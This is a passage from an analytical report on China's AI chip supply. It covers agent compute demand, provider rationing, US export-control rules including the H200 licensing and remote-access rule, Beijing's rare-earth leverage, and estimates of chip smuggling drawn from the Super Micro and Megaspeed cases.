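Agents are much more demanding. DeepSeek's revenue per chip covers both reading and writing, so it gives a rough way to turn a customer's spending into chips. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices and 80% load, each 950DT earned about 118 yuan an hour, or $17, as Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*. Suppose a million developers each spend $200 a month on V4.1 Flash, as much as Garcia spends on Chinese models:

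chips needed = monthly spending ÷ (revenue per chip-hour × hours in a month)

$200 million ÷ ($17 × 720) ≈ 16,000 chips

China could easily spare that many chips, but 100 million workers using agents as heavily would need about 1.6 million, five times Huawei's expected 2026 output of 950DTs. An unnamed rival system in DeepSeek's comparison earned 318 yuan per chip-hour. According to *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026), it probably used Nvidia's B200 or GB200. The same 100 million workers would need about 600,000 of those chips, a tenth of Nvidia's expected 2026 output.

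The estimate depends heavily on DeepSeek's efficiency and prices. Epoch AI puts the gross margin on DeepSeek's V4 models at 70% to 80%, while Z.ai's margin on the same kind of sales was 24.6% in the first half of 2026. Z.ai therefore spends about three times as much to earn a dollar, and might need about three times as many chips for the same revenue. Demand also falls at night, so a real service would need extra chips to meet daytime demand. However, customers who pay DeepSeek's higher daytime prices get fewer tokens for their $200, which would reduce the number of chips needed.

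Heim's argument is therefore much stronger for agents than for chatbots. China has enough chips to give most of its people a good chatbot, but not enough to run agents throughout the day for a large part of its workforce.

### Rationing and price rises in 2026

Chinese providers were already struggling to serve agents early in the year. In January Z.ai limited sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level, and in April it refunded some customers. Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package, and its more expensive one often sold out. ByteDance turned off a phone feature of its chatbot Doubao over the Spring Festival holiday to save chips. These cases come from the digest accompanying Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, blamed agents, which can use tens or hundreds of times as many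 tokens per task.

Research and customer use were competing for the same chips, as Lin had said at AGI-Next. Over the holiday, Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential work to free compute for its models.

Prices rose too. Z.ai raised the price of new coding subscriptions by at least 30% in February, as Li and Cash (2026) report in *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*. In April Alibaba Cloud charged 5% to 34% more for AI computing, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba Cloud raises AI service prices by up to 34%* (2026). DeepSeek introduced new peak and off-peak prices in August, which give customers a reason to avoid the busiest hours.

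The rationing is stronger evidence of a Chinese shortage than the price rises, because a company with idle chips would not normally turn customers away. Alibaba attributed its price rises to global demand and supply-chain costs, and *Cloud providers seen pushing up AI service rates* (Cheng, 2026) describes the Chinese increases as part of a worldwide wave. But American companies also rationed. In April Anthropic stopped letting subscribers to Claude Code, its coding agent, use their plans with outside agents such as OpenClaw, which used too many tokens to be profitable.

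### Chinese models on other people's chips

Foreign companies can run Chinese open-weight models on their own chips, so China's compute shortage need not limit the models' use abroad. Airbnb's customer-service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

Developers use Chinese models heavily on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. In the week to November 22, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of its 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The brokerage CLSA calculated that they had about 65% of the tokens in September but only 30% of the spending, according to 东方财富网's *中国大模型狂揽Token消耗量65% 机构解读反超美国原因* (2026). Their share of spending was smaller because they cost roughly 80% less than American models.

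OpenRouter is too small to represent the whole market. According to Wallstreetcn, DeepSeek reported in October that a single cluster could handle 155 trillion tokens a day. That is about five times OpenRouter's daily total in November, though many of DeepSeek's tokens were probably repeated text.

Most of the income from an open model goes to whichever company runs it. When Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash on August 26, it handled 88% of the model's tokens on OpenRouter. Within 20 days, another 26 providers were offering the model, eight of them at lower prices, and Z.ai's share had fallen to 22%. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* gives these figures in a summary of Epoch AI's research on Chinese companies' revenue. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

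DeepSeek can use more than 70% of its compute for training because it doesn't have to serve everyone who wants its models. Its own chip supply therefore mainly limits its research, regardless of how much compute China needs for widespread use. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) write that the company "cannot buy the compute it needs" and expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, perhaps by 2027.

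Moonshot is trying to get some of the money back. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot has reportedly asked for up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from the model.

Foreign chips do less for Beijing's plan to spread AI within China. The chips Airbnb uses to run Qwen don't help a Chinese hospital, except perhaps through improvements to the model that foreign developers publish.

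### Revenue and investment

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI companies were earning AI revenue at an annual rate of $11 billion, about 10% of the $105 billion rate for OpenAI and Anthropic combined (EconoTimes, *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate*, 2026). ByteDance led the Chinese companies with $4 billion. The research firm Rhodium Group reached a similar total of $10.7 billion for seven companies.

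Chinese companies' revenue may understate how much people use their models. If these companies charge 80% less per token everywhere, as they do on OpenRouter, $11 billion in revenue pays for about half as many tokens as $105 billion, not a tenth as many. In addition, most users of Chinese chatbots pay nothing. Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, and 6% of the people using MiniMax's consumer apps pay for them.

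The revenue figure also suggests that paying customers do not yet use most of China's compute. At $17 an hour, about 74,000 of Huawei's 950DTs running all year would earn the whole $11 billion. At Z.ai's margins the number might be over 200,000, still a small part of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use. Free users, training and older chips must account for much of the rest. One startup can also be short of chips while there are spare ones elsewhere in the country.

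Low revenue makes it harder for Chinese AI companies to buy more chips. Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese companies will invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion for American data centres, according to 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Caixin's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's forecasts $140 billion to $165 billion for China's leading technology companies and over $785 billion for the six largest American cloud companies. By both estimates, American spending will be about five to six times as high. The gap in new compute is probably larger, since Huawei's chips deliver less speed per dollar than Nvidia's.

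Chinese companies are already straining to spend this much. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of −16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, down from 170 billion a year earlier. State plans do not make up the difference. In June Bloomberg reported a five-year, 2 trillion yuan programme for data centres, which the research firm Trivium China (2026) called "peanuts" because it comes to about $60 billion a year. Trivium thinks China will need to spend much more to spread AI through its economy, which supports Heim's side of the argument.

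### Military use

Chan told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both offence and defence. The Jamestown Foundation found that Chinese military applications already use models built partly by distillation, so an older model is evidently good enough for some of this work. Like similar civilian work, planning supplies or sorting reports probably doesn't require the latest model.

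The armed forces also need far fewer chips than the whole economy. A million military staff who used agents as heavily as Garcia would need the same 16,000 chips as a million developers, and the government could give them priority. A national shortage would then mainly affect civilian users and labs.

Cyberattack and cyberdefence are different because the two sides' models compete directly. A defender with a better model may find and repair a flaw before an attacker with an older model finds it. The best open-weight models are still six or seven months behind closed ones at such tasks. An attacker could use more inference to make up for part of that lag, by searching more software or trying more often, but this would not help with flaws that the older model cannot exploit at all.

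### Limits on the American side

American companies have more chips than Chinese companies, but also more demand. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Suppliers of electricity and chips cannot easily expand that fast.

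Power is the clearest limit. The International Energy Agency expects American data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 49 gigawatts. That is about 9% of the country's electricity and more than twice what they used in 2024. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 alone, mostly solar and wind. Even if those plants average only a fifth of their maximum output, they supply about 108 gigawatts, more than double the 2030 forecast for American data centres. Chan blames slow permits, long waits for grid connections and shortages of transformers and high-voltage equipment for holding back American construction, and he asked Congress to address them.

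Nvidia, AMD and Google also compete for TSMC's most advanced production lines. TSMC is building three more factories with such lines, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, but they won't start production until 2027 or 2028. American companies can buy high-bandwidth memory freely, but the supply from its mostly Korean makers limits how fast they can install AI chips.

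## How US export controls act on the chip supply

The United States requires a licence to sell Chinese companies most finished AI chips, the best high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the machines that make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews each application under a published policy. For the most sensitive goods, the policy is a "presumption of denial", so exporters can expect a refusal. Under "case-by-case" review, the outcome depends on the details of the sale. BIS also claims authority over many goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Without that claim it could do little, because most of the crucial factories are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

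### Machines and memory

The United States and its allies began limiting sales of chipmaking machines to China under the first Trump administration and tightened the limits under Biden. The limits keep SMIC from buying ASML's most advanced lithography machines. In December 2024, BIS added eight entries to its list of controlled goods and revised eight more, covering machines, HBM and related software, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS also extended its authority to more goods made outside the United States.

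The controls still allow some access to older technology. The December 2024 rule permits limited exports to less advanced factories under strict conditions, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. SMIC can also keep using the machines it already has.

The memory ban applies to memory sold on its own. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Nvidia's H200 contains HBM3e, a type that exporters may not sell to China separately. A Chinese company with a licensed H200 therefore gets memory that Huawei may not buy for its own chips. The ban hurts Chinese chipmakers much more than it hurts companies that buy finished chips.

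### Foreign factories

US export controls bar TSMC and other foreign factories from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers. Huawei got around this through a proxy, and TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for it in 2023 and 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so the dies are enough for about 1.5 million chips, as many as Huawei expected to ship in 2026.

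In January 2025, BIS made factories responsible for checking whether the processors they make are restricted, under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A factory must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless BIS has approved or authorised its designer. The factory can overcome this presumption with evidence, but BIS reduced the ways of doing so in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The remaining options depend on where the designer or its parent company is based. A front company would now find it harder to place the order that Huawei's proxy placed. Chinese designers can still have simpler chips made abroad.

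### Finished chips

The first controls, in October 2022, covered any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. BIS partly reopened the market on January 15, 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

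TPP = trillions of operations a second × bits per operation

To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the same as the H100, so its TPP is about 15,800. AMD's MI325X meets both limits. Nvidia's B300 does 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, so BIS still presumes denial.

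The exporter has to show that the sale will not delay deliveries to any American customer or take factory capacity away from chips for the United States. The chips have to pass through the United States, where an independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment and the government collects a 25% tariff. The buyer cannot be a military user and has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. A buyer that rents out the chips also needs permission from BIS before giving a model trained on them to a customer who was not disclosed in the licence application.

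The rule also bars an exporter from sending China more than half as much of a product, measured in TPP, as it has shipped to American customers since the product's launch. In December 2025, before BIS published the rule, the Council on Foreign Relations warned about the effects of Nvidia selling China three million H200s in 2026. The cap makes sales of that size nearly impossible. By the Council's figures, Nvidia made at most 2.5 million AI chips in 2024 and about a million of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, in 2025. Even if all 3.5 million had been H200s for American customers, the cap would have been 1.75 million.

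### What Nvidia sold, and why it stopped

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave investors that figure on November 17 and said the company was no longer shipping the chips. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

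Politics may have contributed to Nvidia's halt in AI chip sales to China. On the same day, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls. The committee's chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognised that national security was bringing major changes to Nvidia's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

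A simpler explanation is that Beijing had not approved large imports of the chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November for that reason, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. A server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan in China a year earlier, or roughly $36,000 of server price per chip. If the chips account for at least two-thirds of that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 65,000 to 100,000 chips. The Hong Kong stock would have cost at least $14 billion. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a sale there would count as an export to China. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters or the stock is much smaller than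 the two people said.

If the 600,000 figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the total rated speed of Huawei's expected 2026 output. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use 2.8 million H100e, and these chips would add about a fifth to that. At the growth rates used earlier to estimate the lag, this increase would shorten the lag by about a month. Three million H200s would have shortened it by three and a half months.

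### Chinese companies abroad

A Chinese company might try to avoid the controls by having a subsidiary in another country buy the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence for such sales since November 2023. In January 2025, BIS moved the requirement into Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan, and that May it announced that it would not enforce the plan. After these changes, exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that it did, wherever the subsidiary is located.

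The January rule keeps a presumption of denial for these subsidiaries, even for the H200. Alibaba could therefore get case-by-case review for H200s delivered to Hangzhou but should expect a refusal for the same chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. Under the guidance, operators of existing data centres may keep using and servicing their chips until further notice.

### Rented computing

Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent American chips in other countries, though they could not own them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, 2026. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term US government documents now use under Executive Order 14434. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing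 Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. BIS reviews applications case by case. In H100s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 220 B300s, and the B300s would fill three of Nvidia's standard racks. Running at a quarter of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need about eight months to repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1, which is almost two years old. But they could fine-tune a model with 32 billion active parameters on 400 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers in about five days. The threshold therefore blocks large training runs but still allows a lot of distillation.

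According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a cluster between linked sites. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would be enough for many small experiments but not for one large training run, because the chips in such a run constantly exchange data.

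The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies after it has received its chips. Data centres that already do so above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable. The public can comment on the rule until January 19.

BIS exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, because it does not consider them the same kind of security threat. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The chips that run these systems can also train language models, so the exemption works only if the data centre's operator knows what its customer is running.

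The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt as long as monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor needs a licence for the same chips. But the American company's supplier needs a licence if the company wants to rent more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese customers. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system.

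### Do the controls slow China or build up Huawei?

The case for the controls rests on the argument that chips are America's lasting advantage. Chris McGuire, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. In his view, advanced computing power is the only American lead left, and selling chips to China gives up that lead. Anthropic also supports the controls, and Lennart Heim's view that America's real advantage is its total compute is another reason to keep them.

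Critics of the controls argue that a company that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, giving Huawei the money and users to improve its chips. They also argue that American companies lose a huge market. In April 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called conceding that market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

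Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about four to seven times its estimated 2025 output. The 2025 estimates ranged from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to 400,000, according to people familiar with Huawei's plans. Measured by rated speed, the 2026 shipments would still be less than 4% of Nvidia's output. That is close to what McGuire predicted, although he expected Huawei's next chips later than they are now due.

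The controls probably added little to that growth by sending Huawei more customers. Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make, and the controls on HBM and chipmaking machines directly limit its production, so more orders would not have raised output much in 2026. The critics' argument also applies only to controls on finished chips, since a ban on lithography machines gives Huawei no new buyers.

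The critics have a better case over the longer term, mainly because of software. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), argues that developers who adapt their programs to domestic chips will have less reason to return to Nvidia's CUDA. Global Times is state-run and has a strong incentive to call the controls self-defeating. But DeepSeek has already adapted V4.1 Flash to Huawei's Ascend chips and published the code for others to use.

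Chen thinks the H20s and H200s already in China can sustain companies' current operations for six to 12 months, and that domestic chips can already do much of the inference. But he expects companies to struggle when they need larger clusters to train their next flagship models, because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months. If he is right, the controls hinder the training of new frontier models most, which is what their supporters want.

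The second claim, about lost sales, is true, but the lost sales have cost Nvidia little so far. China provided 20% to 25% of the company's revenue before the controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported that its sales of data-centre chips there were essentially nil by autumn 2025. Yet Nvidia took in $96.2 billion in its second quarter of fiscal 2027, more than twice as much as a year earlier. It expected about $108 billion in the next quarter, and the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China would be about 2% of that.

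Nvidia could grow without China because it had more buyers than chips. As long as that lasts, selling a chip to Alibaba mostly means that another customer goes without one. Losing Chinese buyers will reduce Nvidia's sales once supply catches up with demand. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker card that needs no exception to the rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Chinese companies evidently still want even Nvidia's weaker products, so the controls have not yet driven them away.

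Prices also reflect the scarcity of the better chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Washington was licensing H200 sales by then, so Beijing was responsible for at least part of the scarcity.

### How Beijing has answered

Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to The Information. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference where possible. This policy makes some sense because it reserves Nvidia's chips for training, which Huawei's chips do worst, and gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market for inference, their strongest area. The state also supports that market with its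 five-year, 2 trillion yuan data-centre programme.

In December 2025, when Beijing was refusing the weaker H20, McGuire argued instead that it was almost certainly bargaining for better chips. Washington then approved the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, but Beijing still held most of them back. It may now be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but a wish to depend less on American suppliers explains its behaviour better. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, told Global Times that Washington eases its controls for a while and then revokes the licences. A Chinese company that expects this has good reason to prefer a domestic supplier.

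China also has a chokepoint, because it refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products. Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven of these metals, including the dysprosium and terbium used in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. That requirement remains in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

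In October 2025, Beijing announced broader export controls on rare earths. The new rules covered five more rare earths and some processing equipment. They also applied to foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, much as American controls apply to foreign chips made with American technology. Beijing suspended the rules for a year after Xi and Trump met in South Korea. On November 9, 2026, it extended the suspension by only two months, to January 10, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

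China separately banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. Beijing has also suspended that ban until January 27 but still forbids sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

Trump said he would allow H200 sales after the summit at which China agreed to suspend its rare-earth controls, so its leverage over rare earths may have helped China get the chips. But Nvidia had also lobbied for the change for months, and some officials worried that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, so it is hard to say how much that leverage contributed.

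Beijing did not retaliate by restricting mineral exports when BIS restricted rented computing. China's Commerce Ministry complained that the rule disrupted global supply chains, but five days after the rule took effect, the ministry extended the suspension of the gallium ban. Both Chinese suspensions expire before February 17, the deadline for data centres that serve Chinese companies to get licences.

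## Smuggled and rented chips

Anyone who can buy H200 servers elsewhere and bring them into mainland China can profit from the high price there. The price gap dates back to at least 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, lists two large batches of H100s at manufacturers' prices of about $25,000 a chip. In 2024 a broker arranged to sell a Chinese customer servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. Another seller got $103 million for about 2,000 chips that had cost roughly $50 million. A third deal was less profitable, with 4,800 chips bought for $180 million and sold for $230 million.

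The roughly $50 million left over in deals like these covers front companies, brokers and shipping, and compensates smugglers for the risk of getting caught. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that several cases from 2024 could each have led to fines of more than $200 million. But leaving aside the risk of prison, a middleman with $53 million to gain would still profit on average if the chance of paying such a fine was below about one in four. CNAS adds that people who smuggle American technology to China have rarely faced any penalty. Reselling the chips inside China isn't illegal there. Smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce export controls.

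In September 2024, the Financial Times found that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, according to the notes to CNAS's study. These lower prices fit poorly with a severe shortage. A Chinese start-up founder estimated that year that China had more than 100,000 H100s, so enough chips may already have been smuggled in to ease the shortage.

### From the supplier to the buyer

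CNAS considers two routes the most likely for smuggling large quantities of chips into China. In one, front companies in other countries buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and ship them on. In the other, a working cloud company buys many more directly from server makers, keeps some and diverts the rest. Sellers told reporters that they used simple tricks such as false labels on shipments.

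Sellers in China offer restricted chips fairly openly. In mid-2024, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them. CNAS found 132 listings on three online marketplaces that December, with a combined stock of perhaps 100,000 H100s, although it considers the sellers' figures unreliable. Many orders are small. One seller told the New York Times that companies bought 200 or 300 chips from him at a time.

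### Epoch AI's estimate, step by step

Epoch AI first listed every case from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone to China or disappeared. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent in compute to 282,000 H100s. Nine-tenths of that compute comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed.

Epoch AI then reduced this figure, because most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. It assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case arrived. For Megaspeed, it allowed for the possibility that none did. It also took off about 20% for errors in the reporting. Finally, it scaled the result up for cases that nobody has discovered:

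smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share detected

The median estimate of smuggled compute is 530,000 H100e. Epoch AI's middle guess is that a quarter of smuggled compute has been discovered, which implies that about 130,000 H100e from the known cases reached China, less than half the amount alleged.

The detection rate affects this estimate more than any other input, and it is also the least certain. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, although one of its notes gives an upper limit of 60%. If 130,000 H100e is 10% of the true total, China has received 1.3 million, but if it is 80%, China has received only about 160,000. The middle guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). Chip smuggling may be easier to detect, since investigators who catch a regular smuggler can trace earlier shipments, but nobody has measured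 its detection rate.

A separate estimate starts from the market inside China:

smuggled compute = number of sellers × compute sold by each ÷ share sold through middlemen

For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It guessed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. With similar assumptions for 2025, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an upper limit of 2.3 million.

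Epoch AI averages the two methods, giving more weight to the first. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of the compute in China at the median, and most of it at the top of the range.

The true range is probably wider, because the two estimates rely partly on the same newspaper investigations. Averaging narrows a range most when the estimates have unrelated errors.

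Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. The table compares the medians, as Epoch AI reports them.

| Year and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
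| 2025, chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

The estimates differ more in H100 equivalents (H100e) than in the number of chips because Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved faster models. For 2025, it assumes about half the chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the Financial Times found widely available in China that summer. The estimates' rough agreement is weaker support because they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for its second estimate.

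### A check from trade records

Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on indictments or news reports. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce a mismatch like this, because the exporter has to hide the servers from American and Malaysian officials, but the importer has less to fear from Chinese ones.

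A shipment seized in Malaysia fits this explanation. In June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers that contained about $13 million of AI chips and were awaiting re-export, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The paperwork described the servers as ordinary computer parts, so they would not have appeared as servers in Malaysia's figures.

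There are innocent explanations too. Customs offices usually record imports by the country that made the goods, but record exports by the last destination the exporter knows of. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore or Hong Kong can therefore count as a Malaysian import in China without counting as a Malaysian export to China. Malaysia builds many servers. Super Micro's new factory in Johor can ship up to 5,000 racks a month, and the Taiwanese company Wiwynn also assembles racks there, according to TrendForce (2025).

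Trade categories are also broad. Tom's Hardware points out that the main customs heading for computers covers everything from cheap laptops to Nvidia's most expensive AI servers. Even a narrower category for servers would include ordinary servers and those with H20 chips, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until April 2025.

If the whole $3.2 billion difference consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 140,000 to 180,000 H100e at the prices in Epoch AI's list, roughly a quarter of Epoch's median estimate of 660,000. Malaysia is only one route, so the trade data are consistent with that estimate, but also with a much lower total.

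### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a California server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Steven Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Willy Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors say a Southeast Asian company bought far more servers than it could store or use, and brokers sent most of them on to China. They also say Sun helped set up dummy servers to deceive a US inspector.

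Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His trial will start in March 2027 instead of November 2026, because his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Prosecutors did not charge the company, which has cut ties with all three men.

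Sun's plea leaves little doubt that the scheme existed, but its size is less certain. The indictment traces only $510 million of servers to China, a fifth of the total, although prosecutors evidently believe most of the rest arrived there too.

### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as equivalent to 111,000 H100s. They may have gone to China, but the shortfall alone does not show where they are. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count all its chips.

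Megaspeed began as the foreign arm of a Chinese video game developer, and its assets grew about 90-fold in 2024 to almost $3 billion, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). It rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, as Tang (2026) notes in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. That business gives it a legitimate reason to buy many chips for Chinese customers, which makes diversion harder to spot from its purchases alone.

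US investigators began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation and said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). A week later, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

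AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12 after scrutiny of his relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, and returned on November 23 under pressure from Trump.

Singapore's part in the case shows how hard it is to enforce American export controls abroad. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police are investigating whether companies made false declarations when they bought servers. The servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police need foreign records to learn where they went next. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent and that repeated requests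 to US authorities for help with the company had achieved little.

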